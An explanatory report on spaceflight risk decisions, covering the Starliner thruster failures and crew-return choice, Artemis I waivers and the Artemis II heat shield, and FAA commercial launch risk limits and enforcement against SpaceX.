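Starliner launched on 5 June 2024. As it approached the station on 6 June, its computer shut down five of its 28 service-module thrusters. The software monitors the pressure in each thruster and stops using any that becomes too weak, because leftover propellant could build up and explode. Losing five thrusters left Starliner unable to move forward and weakened its control of pitch and yaw.

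The investigators concluded that the oxidizer had probably begun to boil in the hot thrusters and that Teflon seals inside the valves had bulged into its path. The heat came from sunlight, repeated firing and the neighboring engines. R&D World reported that engineers suspected manual flying had worsened the problem by requiring more firings, but the investigators found that it had not specifically contributed to the shutdowns.

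Controllers test-fired the thrusters one at a time and recovered four of the five. The fifth produced less than a tenth of its normal pressure. With the four working again, Starliner docked.

According to SpaceQ (2026), Isaacman later said that "flight rules were appropriately challenged" during the approach. The investigators also praised the decision to dock. They judged that backing off for another attempt, or returning to Earth at once, could have worsened the thruster problems and increased the astronauts' risk of dying.

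A rule against continuing an approach makes sense if the spacecraft is safer farther from the station. Starliner probably would not have been safer, because backing off and trying again would have meant more thruster firings and more heat. An immediate return would also have relied on the faulty propulsion system before anyone had time to study it.

Starliner's situation resembled that of STS-51-F, when Jenny Howard had the engine limits inhibited because a shutdown had become the greater danger. It differed from the night before Challenger's last launch, when managers could have waited for warmer weather at little risk to the crew. Starliner's controllers also tested the thrusters before relying on them.

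Dillon and Tinsley's experiments on near misses showed that success can make a risky decision look better than it was. But the case for docking compares the options that the controllers had at the time, so it would have been just as strong if a sixth thruster had failed. It could be wrong only if backing away was safer than the investigators believed, which nobody can now test.

None of this means the flight was safe. Amit Kshatriya, NASA's associate administrator, said, "We almost did have a really terrible day" (FOX 35 Orlando, *Boeing Starliner*, 2026).

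### Deciding how to bring the crew home

Once astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams were aboard the station, NASA had time to investigate. It could bring them home in Starliner, or send Starliner back without them and bring them home later in a SpaceX Dragon.

Engineers fired a thruster at NASA's White Sands Test Facility in New Mexico to reproduce the failures. According to SpaceNews, Commercial Crew Program manager Steve Stich said at a 10 July briefing that the tests had not reached the temperatures engineers had hoped for based on the flight data. By 18 July the team had started taking the thruster apart, and NASA was planning an agency readiness review before any return.

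The ground tests eventually reproduced the bulging seals and showed that a seal could regain its shape as it cooled. This helped explain why four thrusters had recovered, but it did not establish how they would behave when they heated up again on the return flight.

Suppose engineers were 90 percent sure of an analysis that put the chance of losing the crew during the return at 1 in 500, but thought the chance would be 1 in 20 if the analysis was wrong. The overall risk would be

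0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0068,

or about 1 in 150. Almost three-quarters of that risk comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. More calculations with the same model would hardly reduce it, whereas a test that reproduced the flight conditions might. NASA therefore did not need to show that Starliner would probably fail to have a good reason not to use it, so long as the crew had a safer way home.

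According to Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, some people in the meetings treated Starliner as safe for the crew's return and looked for evidence to support that plan, while others thought it should be "no-go" until NASA knew how to prevent the failures from recurring during the return. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* reports that many of those involved believed NASA was following the first approach, and that the ambiguity lasted through the summer.

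Some people felt that NASA had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove that it was safe. Thiokol's engineers and the team assessing Columbia's wing had faced a similar reversal of the burden of proof. One person said that arguing against the prevailing view was like "pushing a rock uphill", and others described yelling in meetings. Managers published no agendas, so people attended every meeting in case the crew's return was decided there.

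In August 2024, NASA decided to bring Starliner back without the astronauts because it could not be sure that the thruster problems would not recur. NASA chose caution this time, probably in part because Wilmore and Williams were safe on the station and could be added to Crew-9, a Dragon mission. Their trip, planned for eight to 14 days, lasted about nine months, and they landed in March 2025. The safety panel commended NASA for putting the astronauts' safety first, according to The Spokesman-Review.

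Starliner left the station in September and landed safely in New Mexico, 93 days after launch. Astronauts aboard would have survived, but one of the capsule's own thrusters, which are separate from the ones that had failed near the station, did not fire during the descent. That left only one thruster to control the affected axis, and the investigators wrote that losing it "would have resulted in a loss of crew" had anyone been aboard.

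The leading theory is that leftover propellant reacted with carbon dioxide to form an acid that corroded the thruster. The summer's debate had centered on the service module's thrusters, so NASA's decision to return Starliner without its crew also protected them from a fault that was not the main reason for the decision. This is a good reason to give weight to unknown problems when a vehicle has already behaved in ways its engineers did not expect.

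### What 66 interviews found

NASA chartered an independent Program Investigation Team in February 2025 to examine the flight's technical, organizational and cultural problems. The team finished its work that November, and NASA released the 312-page report on 19 February 2026. The organizational findings are based on survey data and interviews with 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers.

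They identified three root causes:

- NASA had taken a hands-off approach to the contract and knew too little about the spacecraft it was accepting.
- Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, and it relied on subcontractors without enough oversight, which left gaps in the hardware's qualification.
- The Commercial Crew Program wanted both companies to succeed and accepted more risk as a result.

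These are explanations of why the organizations missed the faults. The physical root cause of the thruster failures was still unknown when NASA published the report, according to Aerospace America. Many technical details in it are redacted, so outsiders cannot fully check how the investigators reached their view of the hardware.

The interviews are good evidence of how people experienced the meetings, but weaker evidence of what better meetings would have changed. The interviewees already knew that NASA had rejected a crewed return, which may have affected their memories. The inspector general's audit supports parts of the account. It found that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience and had accepted unrealistic schedules. NASA also did not use its limited contractual right to see Boeing's data from flight simulator training, so it never fully analyzed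 the failures in the simulations.

In the five years before the crewed flight, the Starliner program was within six months of a planned launch for 41 months, or about two-thirds of the time. With launch so close, managers would reject a hypothetical nine-month realistic thruster test as too slow, even though the launch eventually slipped by years, leaving time for several such tests. The investigators linked the constantly approaching launch dates to fatigue, lost trust and limits on engineers' work to reduce risk.

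The third root cause is harder to correct because the goal behind it was sensible. NASA wanted two spacecraft so that trouble with one would not strand its astronauts, and in 2024 Dragon made it possible to send Starliner home empty. But a second provider is useful only if it is safe. Isaacman defended keeping Starliner, saying that the country benefits from having several ways to reach orbit. He also said that the wish for two providers had influenced engineering decisions during the flight. Future managers will face the same pressure as long as Starliner is the only alternative to Dragon that is close to flying.

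### Twenty-one months to declare a mishap

At NASA, the class of a mishap depends on its consequences. Type A is the most serious and includes the losses of Challenger and Columbia. It also covers accidents that cause more than $2 million in damage or an unexpected departure from controlled flight, so nobody has to be hurt. A NASA research aircraft that landed with its wheels up in early 2026 fell into the same class. (The FAA has its own definition for the launches it licenses.)

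Starliner lost control during its approach on 6 June 2024, but NASA did not declare a Type A mishap until February 2026, when it released the report. NASA cited the loss of maneuverability and the financial damage. The inspector general counted 21 months of delay and blamed ambiguities in NASA's reporting rules.

NASA could also have used a lesser label, "high-visibility close call", while the two astronauts were still on the station. It had applied that label to the uncrewed 2019 test, NASA reported at the time. In 2024, it used neither label for the crewed flight.

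A declaration would have moved responsibility for the investigation to NASA's safety office, outside the program that had a stake in Starliner's success. Without one, the safety panel found, staff at NASA and Boeing were unsure who could make decisions and who owned the risk. Precourt said that an early declaration would have "dramatically improved" communication about decision-making authority and about the main plan for getting the crew home. Classification also mattered after STS-112, when managers logged the foam loss as an action instead of an anomaly, so no one had to resolve it before the next launch.

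A declaration would have given the safety office a clear role while the return was still undecided. The panel's argument is strongest here, because much of the summer's confusion was about who had to prove what to whom. But a declaration would not have shown engineers what was happening inside the valves, and it could have taken time from specialists who already complained that they had too little to study the data.

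The panel recommended that NASA make its rules unambiguous and require a timely declaration after any event that affects the safety of a crew or spacecraft. The inspector general also recommended clearer rules. NASA agreed to all six of the audit's recommendations, according to Howell (2026, *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*).

### Boeing's response and Starliner-1

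Boeing did not take part in NASA's February briefing. It said in a statement that it had made substantial progress in correcting the technical problems, had made cultural changes that "directly align with the findings in the report", and remained committed to NASA's aim of having two crew providers. Payload reported that Boeing had carried out its own investigation.

Isaacman said that NASA would not fly another crew on Starliner until it had understood and corrected the technical causes, fully qualified the propulsion system and carried out the appropriate recommendations. He also refused to set another series of launch dates that NASA would probably miss. It was a useful time to set these conditions because no crew was waiting to launch.

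The next flight, Starliner-1, will carry cargo but no astronauts. NASA had hoped to launch it in April 2026. In September, NASA and Boeing moved it to December or January, with a crewed flight to follow by 2028. Emily B (2026) reported on 27 October in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* that the spacecraft was fully assembled and scheduled to launch in January 2027.

Boeing has added heat shielding, parts that carry heat away from the thrusters, and protective tape on the propellant lines. Starliner-1 will fire the thrusters in orbit while engineers measure their temperature and performance, which earlier ground tests did not reproduce well. Mynavi News' *ボーイングの宇宙船「スターライナー」、2028年の有人飛行再開をめざす NASAが示した改修計画とは* (2026) reports that Boeing will also replace the capsule's thruster valves and protect them from corrosion before a crew flies.

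Under the plan, NASA and Boeing will finish redesigning the service module's valves, whose seals bulged in 2024, only after Starliner-1. Unless they add another uncrewed flight, the new valves will first fly with astronauts aboard. NASA and Boeing will then have to rely on ground tests to justify using the valves, and those tests must reproduce the heat of a real flight much better than the tests before 2024 did.

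The crewed flights also need a new rocket, because the Atlas V that launches Starliner is due to retire. NASA plans to certify Vulcan, the Atlas V's successor, to replace it. In November 2026 a Vulcan failed during its climb to orbit and lost 40 satellites, according to CBS News' *United Launch Alliance loses Vulcan rocket and 40 Amazon Leo internet satellites*. The manufacturer did not give a cause in its first statement. NASA will have to assess that failure, as well as Boeing's repairs, before it puts another crew on Starliner.

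## Artemis I waivers and the Artemis II heat shield

To launch Artemis I in November 2022, NASA extended the certified life of some hardware and accepted storm damage to the Orion capsule. The flight's worst problem, which was unrelated to these exceptions, was the loss of charred material from more than 100 places on Orion's heat shield. NASA later flew four astronauts around the Moon with a heat shield of the same basic design.

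| Exception on Artemis I | Original limit | New limit or accepted condition | Who agreed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight termination system, August 2022 | Launch within 20 days of a full test | 25 days | The Space Force unit that runs the launch range | Battery test data extending well past 25 days |
| Flight termination system, September 2022 | 25 days | Launch on 27 September or 2 October, about 44 or 49 days after the test | The Space Force | An analysis that NASA declined to describe |
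| Booster joints | 12 months after stacking began | 23 months | NASA, on the basis of engineering analysis | Analysis of the stacked joints |
| Caulk on Orion | A complete seal | About 10 feet of it torn | NASA's mission management team | Debris analysis and aerodynamic modeling |

### A 20-day clock and a 12-month clock

A flight termination system destroys a rocket that veers off course, before it can endanger people on the ground. The Space Force sets the rules for these systems at Kennedy Space Center, so NASA had to ask it for a waiver. Mulloy, by contrast, had lifted a constraint he had imposed himself.

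The rule required NASA to test the whole system with its flight batteries installed, then launch within 20 days or test again. Jeff Spaulding, the NASA test director for the launch, told NASASpaceflight (2021) that the 20 days were already a concession, because the new rocket took longer to prepare than the range normally expected. Technicians could reach the system only in the Vehicle Assembly Building, about four miles from the pad. After the test they needed 13 days to finish the rocket, move it and get it ready, which left a week for launch attempts.

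NASA wanted launch attempts on 29 August, 2 September and 5 September, but the third date fell outside the limit. Space Launch Delta 45, the Space Force unit that runs the range, extended the limit to 25 days for this mission. John Shannon, the former Shuttle manager who by then ran Boeing's work on the rocket, explained in Aviation Week's *SLS Rollout To Launchpad Reset For Aug. 16* that his team had shown the range that the batteries' qualification data "far exceeded the 25 days".

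An engine sensor and a hydrogen leak then stopped the first two attempts, and NASA asked for several more weeks. The Space Force agreed again. At a briefing on 23 September, reporters asked John Blevins, the chief engineer for SLS, what had persuaded the range and whether later rockets would still have a 20-day limit. SpacePolicyOnline's *Weather Notwithstanding, NASA Sticks with Tuesday for Next Artemis Launch Attempt* reports that he said giving details "would be silly" because the analysis involved too many parameters.

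Those details mattered because good batteries may not have been enough. Spaulding had said that the test gave the range confidence that the system still worked and that nothing in it had changed. He had also said that the batteries had a separate life of 90 days after activation. By his account, the batteries would have been well within their life on 2 October, and the harder question was whether anything else had changed while the rocket stood on the pad and was repeatedly fueled. But Judd Frieling, a NASA flight director, told reporters that the batteries had been certified for only 20 days, SpaceNews reported. The Space Force may have had good answers about both the batteries and the rest of the system, but outsiders could not check them.

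The waiver had a safety argument as well as a schedule argument. Without it, NASA would have had to roll the rocket back to the assembly building and out again, and every trip put stress on the vehicle. Hurricane Ian forced NASA to roll it back anyway. Managers had said that technicians would service the system during any return and restart its clock, so the November launch did not show whether a 49-day-old test would have been good enough.

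The boosters had a longer time limit. NASA certified their joints for 12 months from 7 January 2021, when technicians placed the first segment on top of the bottom one. Spaceflight Now's *NASA proceeds with SLS booster stacking in Florida before core stage arrives* describes the limit as a holdover from the Shuttle. John Honeycutt, then the SLS program manager, said that an engineering review could extend it. His teams took measurements as they stacked each segment, partly to have data for an extension if they needed one.

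By November 2022, NASA's analysis covered the joints for up to 23 months, and the new limits ran out on 9 December for one part and 14 December for another. Jim Free, who ran NASA's exploration programs, told reporters that engineers had to revisit the assumptions each time they extended the limits and could not "just go forever" (Tingley, 2022, *NASA's Artemis 1 moon rocket boosters could expire in December*). Artemis I launched on 16 November, a little over 22 months after the joints' time limit began. Space Explored (2024) reported that its boosters performed without defects.

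NASA soon treated that success as a precedent. In December 2024, before technicians resumed stacking the Artemis II boosters, Amit Kshatriya, who then ran NASA's Moon to Mars office, said he expected to get 18 to 24 months from them "pretty comfortably". The Space Review's *Artemis reentry* (2024) quotes him on the danger that months of compression at the joints might let propellant shift away from its liner. He was confident because engineers could monitor the segments and because Artemis I had flown well. Monitoring is the better reason, since two sound boosters from one flight are too small a sample to show much.

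Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026, nearly 16 months after stacking began, so both SLS flights so far have exceeded the 12-month limit. If the limit was carried over from a different rocket, NASA would do better to set a new one from SLS data, because a limit that every flight exceeds is no longer useful as a warning.

### Left on the pad for Hurricane Nicole

NASA moved the rocket back to the pad on 4 November 2022, when forecasters expected a disorganized storm to bring winds of no more than 46 mph. The storm, Nicole, strengthened into a hurricane and struck on 10 November with winds of 75 mph, according to Aviation Week's *SLS-Orion On Track For Nov. 16 Launch Attempt*. The rocket could withstand 85 mph winds on the pad. NASA reported that the winds came close to the certified limits but did not exceed them, so it needed no waiver for leaving the rocket outside.

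Moving it had risks too. The rocket could travel only in sustained winds below 40 knots (about 46 mph), and Free feared a breakdown that would leave it stranded between the pad and the building. He told SpaceNews that he did not think the rocket would have survived that. NASA had also made several trips to the pad that year. AVweb's *NASA’s Artemis I To Remain Outdoors As Nicole Approaches* quotes an Ars Technica report that, according to a source, the rocket's allowance had only one trip left. NASA had not confirmed this.

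The storm tore caulk from a seam between Orion and its launch abort system, the small rocket on top that would pull a crew away from a failing launch. The caulk smoothed the airflow over a gap, and technicians could not repair or remove it at the pad. Spectrum News 13 (2022) reported that mission manager Mike Sarafin acknowledged a "non-zero chance" that more caulk would come off during launch.

The mission management team reviewed the flight rationale on 14 November and accepted the risk. Engineers were most concerned about the period between Mach 2 and Mach 3.5, when the air was still dense enough to slow loose caulk sharply and make the rocket hit it hard. They expected the caulk to strike a sturdy adapter between the rocket's two main stages. They also considered impacts on the stages and boosters, but Sarafin told SpaceNews that other debris hazards NASA had already accepted covered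 these cases.

When reporters compared the loose caulk with the Shuttle's foam, Sarafin replied that the physics was the same but the critical parts were in different places, according to Spaceflight Now's *Engineers assessing hurricane-damaged insulation before Artemis launch Wednesday*. He was right about the main difference, since foam from the Shuttle's tank could hit the orbiter's fragile heat protection, while Orion rides on top of SLS with its heat shield covered. Artemis I also carried no crew. But NASA was still studying why the caulk had come off under a fraction of the force it would meet in flight, so its rationale relied almost entirely on the damage loose caulk could do, with hardly any weight given to how much might come off.

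### How trapped gas cracked the heat shield

Orion returned on 11 December 2022. Its heat shield is 16.5 feet across and consists of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a resin filled with silica fibers, bonded to the base of the capsule. Avcoat protects the crew by slowly breaking down as its surface heats up. The resin turns into gas and a layer of char, a process called pyrolysis. The gas seeps out through the char, which gradually wears away and carries heat with it.

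Engineers had expected the char to wear away smoothly, but pieces of it cracked and broke off. The sensors showed nothing that would have hurt a crew, and the cabin stayed at around 75°F. The damage was still alarming because nobody had predicted it and a heat shield has no backup. The Space Review noted that NASA released no images of the shield during its investigation, and that the only photographs came from a report by the agency's inspector general.

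The cause lay in the path that Orion took home. On a skip entry, the capsule dips into the upper atmosphere, rises again, and then descends for good, which lets it fly farther and choose its landing site. NASA explained the sequence in December 2024:

1. During the first dip, the Avcoat heated up and began to produce gas.
2. As Orion climbed, the heating eased. The surface stopped forming new char quickly, but the material beneath was still hot and still producing gas.
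3. Uncharred Avcoat is much less permeable than char, meaning that gas cannot pass through it easily. The gas had nowhere to go, so pressure built up and cracked the material.
4. On the second descent, the cracked char came off in pieces.

Before the flight, NASA had tested Avcoat for a skip entry at much higher heating rates than Orion later met. The strong heating made a permeable char that let gas escape, so the tests did not reveal the problem even though they looked harsher than the flight. Kshatriya also blamed smaller changes, including a new Avcoat formulation, a new block shape, and the gradual loss of knowledge since Apollo about how to make the material. Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry*, published on the eve of the Artemis II landing, reported that Apollo's engineers had known about the permeability problem and designed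 their shields to avoid it.

Investigators removed about 200 samples from the shield and compared them with data from its temperature and pressure sensors. The best clue was that a few patches of Avcoat that happened to be permeable before launch did not crack. Because these patches flew on the same capsule as the rest of the shield, permeability was the main difference between them and the Avcoat that cracked.

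On its own, the lack of damage on the patches could have been luck, because they made up only a small percentage of the shield. If the 103 damaged spots had fallen at random, the chance that all of them would miss the patches would be about 4 percent (0.97¹⁰³) if the patches covered 3 percent of the shield, and about 36 percent if they covered 1 percent.

The engineers therefore tried to make Avcoat crack. NASA's Ames Research Center in California has arc jets, machines that heat a stream of gas with an electric arc and blow it over a sample. After upgrading them, the team reproduced the heating that the sensors had recorded on Artemis I, including the lull between the two dips, and the samples cracked as the shield had. Reproducing a failure on demand is strong evidence for its cause. NASA had not yet reproduced the fault in the Shuttle's fuel sensors when it prepared to launch with one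 of them broken. The Artemis I investigation included 121 tests in eight campaigns, some of which used lasers to heat the material.

### The argument for flying the same shield

By then, the same kind of heat shield was already attached to the Artemis II capsule. Spaceflight Now reported that replacing it would have delayed the mission by 18 months or more. In December 2024, NASA announced that it would keep the shield and change the capsule's reentry path.

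NASA made this choice even though the new shield was worse in the respect that mattered most, its permeability. According to *Artemis II's last test* (Krishna, 2026), it was less permeable than the Artemis I shield. NASA had made it that way so that inspectors could more easily test the bonds between the blocks and the capsule. The patches that had survived the first flight were therefore evidence for the cause of the damage, but they gave no assurance about the second shield. The flight rationale had to rest on the reentry path, and it had four steps.

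| Step | Claim | Support | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Gas cracked the Avcoat when heating eased and the gas could not escape | Permeable patches survived; samples cracked in the arc jet | Another cause might have contributed |
| Environment | A shorter skip would keep the char forming and the gas escaping | Laboratory tests of the modified path | Ground tests cannot recreate every condition of reentry |
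| Prediction | Artemis II would lose some char, but much less than Artemis I | Follows from the first two steps | The new path might cause a different kind of damage |
| Backup | If large pieces of the shield came off anyway, the crew would survive | Heating tests on the structure beneath | The tests might not match a real hole in a real shield |

For the second step, NASA capped the distance Orion could fly between entering the atmosphere and the end of significant heating at 1,775 nautical miles. Rick Henfling, the entry flight director, told Krishna that the capsule would still skip, but less. The cap meant that Orion could no longer fly as far to avoid bad weather at the landing site, and Kshatriya said that it removed about half of each launch window. It also lengthened the period of strong heating, which NASA wanted because such heating keeps the char permeable.

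The fourth step does not depend on the explanation of the cracks. NASA's engineers called it a "damage tolerance evaluation", or informally "What if we're wrong". They exposed the composite base beneath the Avcoat to intense heat for periods from 10 seconds up to 10 minutes, which is longer than Orion's heating would last. They found that the structure would stay solid, the crew would be safe inside, and the capsule could still land watertight in the ocean.

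Invented numbers show how much this step could reduce the risk. If there was a 1-in-20 chance that the first three steps would fail badly and the shield would lose large pieces, and a 1-in-20 chance that the base would then fail too, the crew's risk from the shield would be 1 in 400. Without the tests, a cautious manager would have had to treat the whole 1-in-20 chance as a threat to the crew. But multiplying the figures assumes the two errors are unrelated. Both parts of the argument relied on ground facilities and much of the same expertise, and NASA had already drawn a wrong conclusion about Avcoat from ground tests once, so the real benefit was probably smaller. Still, the Shuttle's managers had no such step for the booster joint or for foam.

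### The outside critics

Paul Hill, NASA's former mission operations director, began his review in spring 2024. His team examined the evidence for three months and agreed with the engineers about the cause. The review was independent of the Orion program, though Hill had spent much of his career at the agency and sat on its safety advisory panel.

Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield researcher who flew on the first Shuttle mission after the Columbia accident, became the best-known opponent of the decision. He argued that NASA did not understand the root cause because it had no validated model combining all the relevant physics, so it could neither predict how the shield would behave nor rule out unintended effects of the new path. He thought more independent researchers, from the Department of Energy or universities, should have examined the work. In a letter to Isaacman,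 he warned that accidents happen when organizations "convince themselves they understand problems they do not".

In January 2026, Isaacman invited Camarda and Danny Olivas, another former astronaut with doubts, to question NASA's engineers. *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions*, a post on Behind the Black, a blog that had campaigned against the flight, quotes Ars Technica's account of the meeting at length. The meeting lasted more than three hours, with two reporters present. Isaacman opened it by saying he had already accepted the decision to fly. The meeting therefore could not easily have stopped the mission, but it made NASA's engineers defend their case to informed opponents before the launch. The engineers brought up the tests of the underlying structure only toward the end, as something that "no one really liked to talk about".

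Those tests changed Olivas's mind. He still agreed with Camarda that NASA did not fully understand the physics, since no facility on Earth can fully recreate a reentry from the Moon. But he accepted the worst-case analysis, and said that NASA had let him look at whatever he wanted and had run independent tests for him. The tests also partly reassured Robert Zimmerman, who writes Behind the Black, but he still thought that NASA's approach was wrong and that schedule had driven it. Camarda remained opposed, and called the flight "playing Russian roulette" with the astronauts' lives.

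Camarda and Olivas agreed about most of the facts but disagreed about whether NASA had to understand the failure completely, or only well enough to avoid the conditions known to cause it and keep the crew safe if the analysis was wrong. Engineers often accept the second standard. Isaacman defended it when he wrote that spaceflight always involves uncertainty, which NASA has to bound through testing and offset with changes to the mission. Camarda's worry was still reasonable because NASA had also trusted its ground tests before Artemis I. The later tests were better because engineers could match them to heating measured on a real flight, but for the new reentry path they had to match a predicted environment that no one had yet flown.

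The astronauts gave weaker reasons for confidence. Reid Wiseman, the commander, said that anyone who had sat through the same meetings would feel as comfortable as he did, but managers who attended the Shuttle's foam briefings had felt comfortable too. Victor Glover, the pilot, credited the critics' "nudging and poking and prodding" with making the team more careful.

Zimmerman's alternative was to replace the shield in 2023 and fly Artemis II without a crew. The uncrewed flight is the better part of his proposal, because it would have removed the risk to the astronauts. Replacing the shield that early might have achieved little, because NASA did not yet know that permeability was the problem and could have built the same flaw again. By December 2024 NASA knew this and could have fitted a better shield, but only after a long delay. The decision to fly was therefore partly a judgement that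 the remaining risk was worth accepting to avoid that delay.

### Nine spots instead of 103

Artemis II splashed down off San Diego on 10 April 2026 with its crew safe. Divers photographed the shield underwater, and NASA (2026) soon reported that it had lost much less char than the Artemis I shield, in fewer and smaller pieces. Some people online thought a white area in the photographs showed that the shield had failed. In WPTV's *After splashdown, NASA pushes back on heat shield concerns spreading online*, Isaacman replied that the area was around a compression pad, one of the points where bolts hold Orion to the module behind it, and that engineers had seen the same thing in arc-jet tests.

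On 15 October, NASA (2026) announced that further analysis had confirmed the early findings. Engineers had counted nine spots of char loss, compared with 103 on Artemis I, and NASA credited the shorter path with a tenfold reduction in cracking and char loss. The Vanguard USA's *NASA* (2026) reports that technicians at Marshall Space Flight Center began taking samples and internal X-rays in August, and that the team is still comparing laser scans of the surface with scans made before the flight to see how much material wore away.

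The result is good evidence that NASA had found the cause. Before the landing, Orion program manager Howard Hu had said that some char loss was possible, but not on the scale of Artemis I. His forecast could have been wrong, though it was easier to meet because he gave no figure. The less permeable shield should have done worse if nothing else had changed, so the improvement is hard to explain without the new reentry path.

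An engineer who was 80 percent sure of the trapped-gas explanation before the flight can update that figure. If the explanation was right, the new path had perhaps a 95 percent chance of greatly reducing the damage. If it was wrong, the damage might still have fallen for some other reason, say 20 percent of the time. After the flight, the engineer's confidence should be

(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.95,

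or 95 percent. The O-ring rationale never earned this kind of support, since the erosion had exceeded its predictions.

The safe return is much weaker evidence of how dangerous the flight was. As with the foam strikes, one safe landing is nearly as likely with a 1-in-20 risk of losing the crew as with a 1-in-1,000 risk. Camarda's comparison to Russian roulette therefore still holds on this point, since a player survives the first pull five times out of six. The count of damaged spots is better evidence than the landing because it shows how far the shield was from failing. Because no large piece came off, the flight did not test the part of the argument that had persuaded Olivas, which concerned the structure beneath the shield.

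NASA has changed how it makes Avcoat for the next heat shield so that the blocks are uniform and more permeable. OKDIARIO's *Del 103 al 9* (2026) reported that technicians had already installed the new shield for Artemis III, which will fly in 2027 and stay in Earth orbit. A capsule returning from low orbit at about 17,500 mph has about half the energy per pound of one returning from the Moon at nearly 25,000 mph. Unless NASA adds a flight, the new Avcoat will first be used for a return from the Moon on Artemis IV, with astronauts aboard. NASA (2024) has said that the landing missions will need the skip entry that Artemis II avoided. The case for flying Artemis IV will depend on the improved arc-jet tests and on the few permeable patches that came through Artemis I intact.

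## Commercial launches: FAA licences, mishap investigations and return to flight

NASA had to judge whether Artemis II was safe enough for its four astronauts, but for a purely commercial launch the FAA considers only the danger to people not involved in the flight. It does not certify rockets as it does airliners. In GAO's *Commercial Space Transportation* (2023), an audit for Congress, FAA officials said they want an operation to "fail safely" when something goes wrong.

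Congress has barred the FAA from proposing safety rules for people aboard commercial spacecraft until 1 January 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*. Until then, a company must tell its passengers about the risks and get their written consent. Congress has also told the FAA to promote the industry it regulates.

### Risk limits and a worked example

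The FAA licenses launches under Part 450 of its regulations. eCFR's *Subpart C—Safety Requirements*, from the government's online edition of the rules, gives these main limits for each launch:

| Who or what is at risk | Limit per launch |
|---|---|
| The public as a whole | 0.0001 expected casualties |
| Workers at neighboring launch sites, as a group | 0.0002 expected casualties |
| Any one member of the public | 1-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty |
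| Any one neighboring worker | 1-in-100,000 chance |
| An aircraft | 1-in-a-million chance of being hit by dangerous debris |

A casualty is a death or serious injury. Expected casualties are the average number per flight if the company could repeat the flight many times. To estimate them, analysts divide the ground into areas. For each area, they multiply the chance that debris lands there by the number of people per square kilometer and by the effective casualty area, then add up the results. The model counts everyone inside the effective casualty area as a casualty and no one outside it.

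Suppose a rocket could drop debris with an effective casualty area of 0.01 square kilometers on a town or on farmland.

| Area | Chance that debris lands there | People per square kilometer | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 4 in a million | 1,000 | 0.00004 |
| Farmland | 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.00005 |

The total is 0.00009, just inside the limit. If a new engine doubles the chance of failure, the total rises to 0.00018 and the company is not allowed to launch. It could evacuate the farmland, which would leave 0.00008 from the town. Keeping the farmland empty would then become a flight commit criterion, the FAA's term for a launch commit criterion that protects the public.

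A company must submit all its flight commit criteria when it applies for a licence. The criteria cover the weather, the readiness of safety-critical systems, and checks that nobody has entered the hazard areas. They also cover lightning, unless the company has built the rocket to withstand a strike.

A limit on average casualties can allow a small risk of a disaster. A 1-in-a-million chance of 50 casualties adds only 0.00005 to the average, so the launch could still pass. The rules therefore also require the company to use a system that ends a dangerous flight, show that no foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 casualties on average, or convince the FAA that the rocket is reliable enough.

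The launch record is far too short to confirm that companies meet these limits. GAO counted 433 commercial flights from 2000 to mid-January 2023, and none killed or seriously injured a member of the public. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for the Shuttle's foam strikes, that record is compatible with a harmful accident on 1 flight in 144, about 70 times the limit. The public's safety depends on the risk calculation, and its most important input, the chance of failure, is hardest to estimate for a new rocket.

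The company must also appoint a safety official, who can examine every part of the operation and has direct access to the mission director, who gives final approval. The mission director must address all the official's concerns. Both work for the company, so the official is less independent than NASA's technical authorities. The rules require procedures for judging readiness, but the company can choose whether those include a readiness meeting.

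### Waiving a risk limit

The FAA used to set separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast, each of 30 expected casualties per million launches. It waived the debris limit for ORBCOMM-2, the first Falcon 9 launch on which SpaceX planned to fly a stage back to the launch site. The FAA's *Waiver of Acceptable Risk Restriction for Launch* replaced the debris limit with a cap of 100 per million, which the Air Force already used, and kept the limits on toxic gas and blast. The FAA found that the launch would not jeopardize public safety or national security and was in the public interest.

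In 2016, the FAA replaced the separate limits for the three hazards with one limit on the total risk. Under the old limits, a launch with a risk of 40 in a million from debris alone needed a waiver, while one with 30 in a million from each hazard, or 90 in total, did not. This inconsistency was a good reason to rewrite the rule instead of waiving it repeatedly. The present limit of 100 in a million treats both launches consistently, although it allows slightly more total risk.

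### Launching without permission

SpaceX launched SN8, a prototype of its Starship rocket, on a test flight in December 2020 even though the FAA had refused its request for a waiver. The waiver would have let SpaceX exceed the maximum allowed public risk, according to SpaceNews (2021). The request concerned the pressure wave from an explosion, which some weather can focus on distant places, where it may break windows.

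SN8 exploded on landing but hurt nobody. An FAA spokesperson said that the inspector at the site had warned SpaceX throughout the launch process (Fox Business, *SpaceX ignored multiple FAA warnings about December Starship launch*). SpaceX staff "assumed that the inspector did not have the latest information", according to Gizmodo (2021), which cited documents seen by The Verge.

The FAA suspended tests at the site that could affect public safety until SpaceX had investigated its safety culture and decision-making and the FAA had approved the company's corrective actions. SpaceX had hoped to launch the next prototype on 28 January 2021, but it flew on 2 February. The FAA took no further enforcement action.

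Jared Zambrano-Stout, a former official in the FAA's space office, told SpaceNews that SpaceX had taken "a calculated risk with your life and property", and warned that weak enforcement would damage the FAA's credibility. In *Another Starship Test Ends With a Bang*, George Nield, who had led the same office for ten years, praised its handling of the case. The FAA wanted to change SpaceX's behavior, and it did get corrective actions. But if a violation delays the next test by only a few days, a company may conclude that breaking the rule is little worse than waiting for better weather.

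SpaceX's later conduct gives some support to Zambrano-Stout. In September 2024, the FAA proposed $633,009 in civil penalties over two 2023 launches. SpaceX had asked in May 2023 to use a new control room and to drop a readiness poll that its procedures required two hours before launch. The FAA alleged that SpaceX used the unapproved room and skipped the poll on 18 June, and used an unapproved propellant farm in July. It proposed $175,000 for each of the June violations and $283,009 for the July one.

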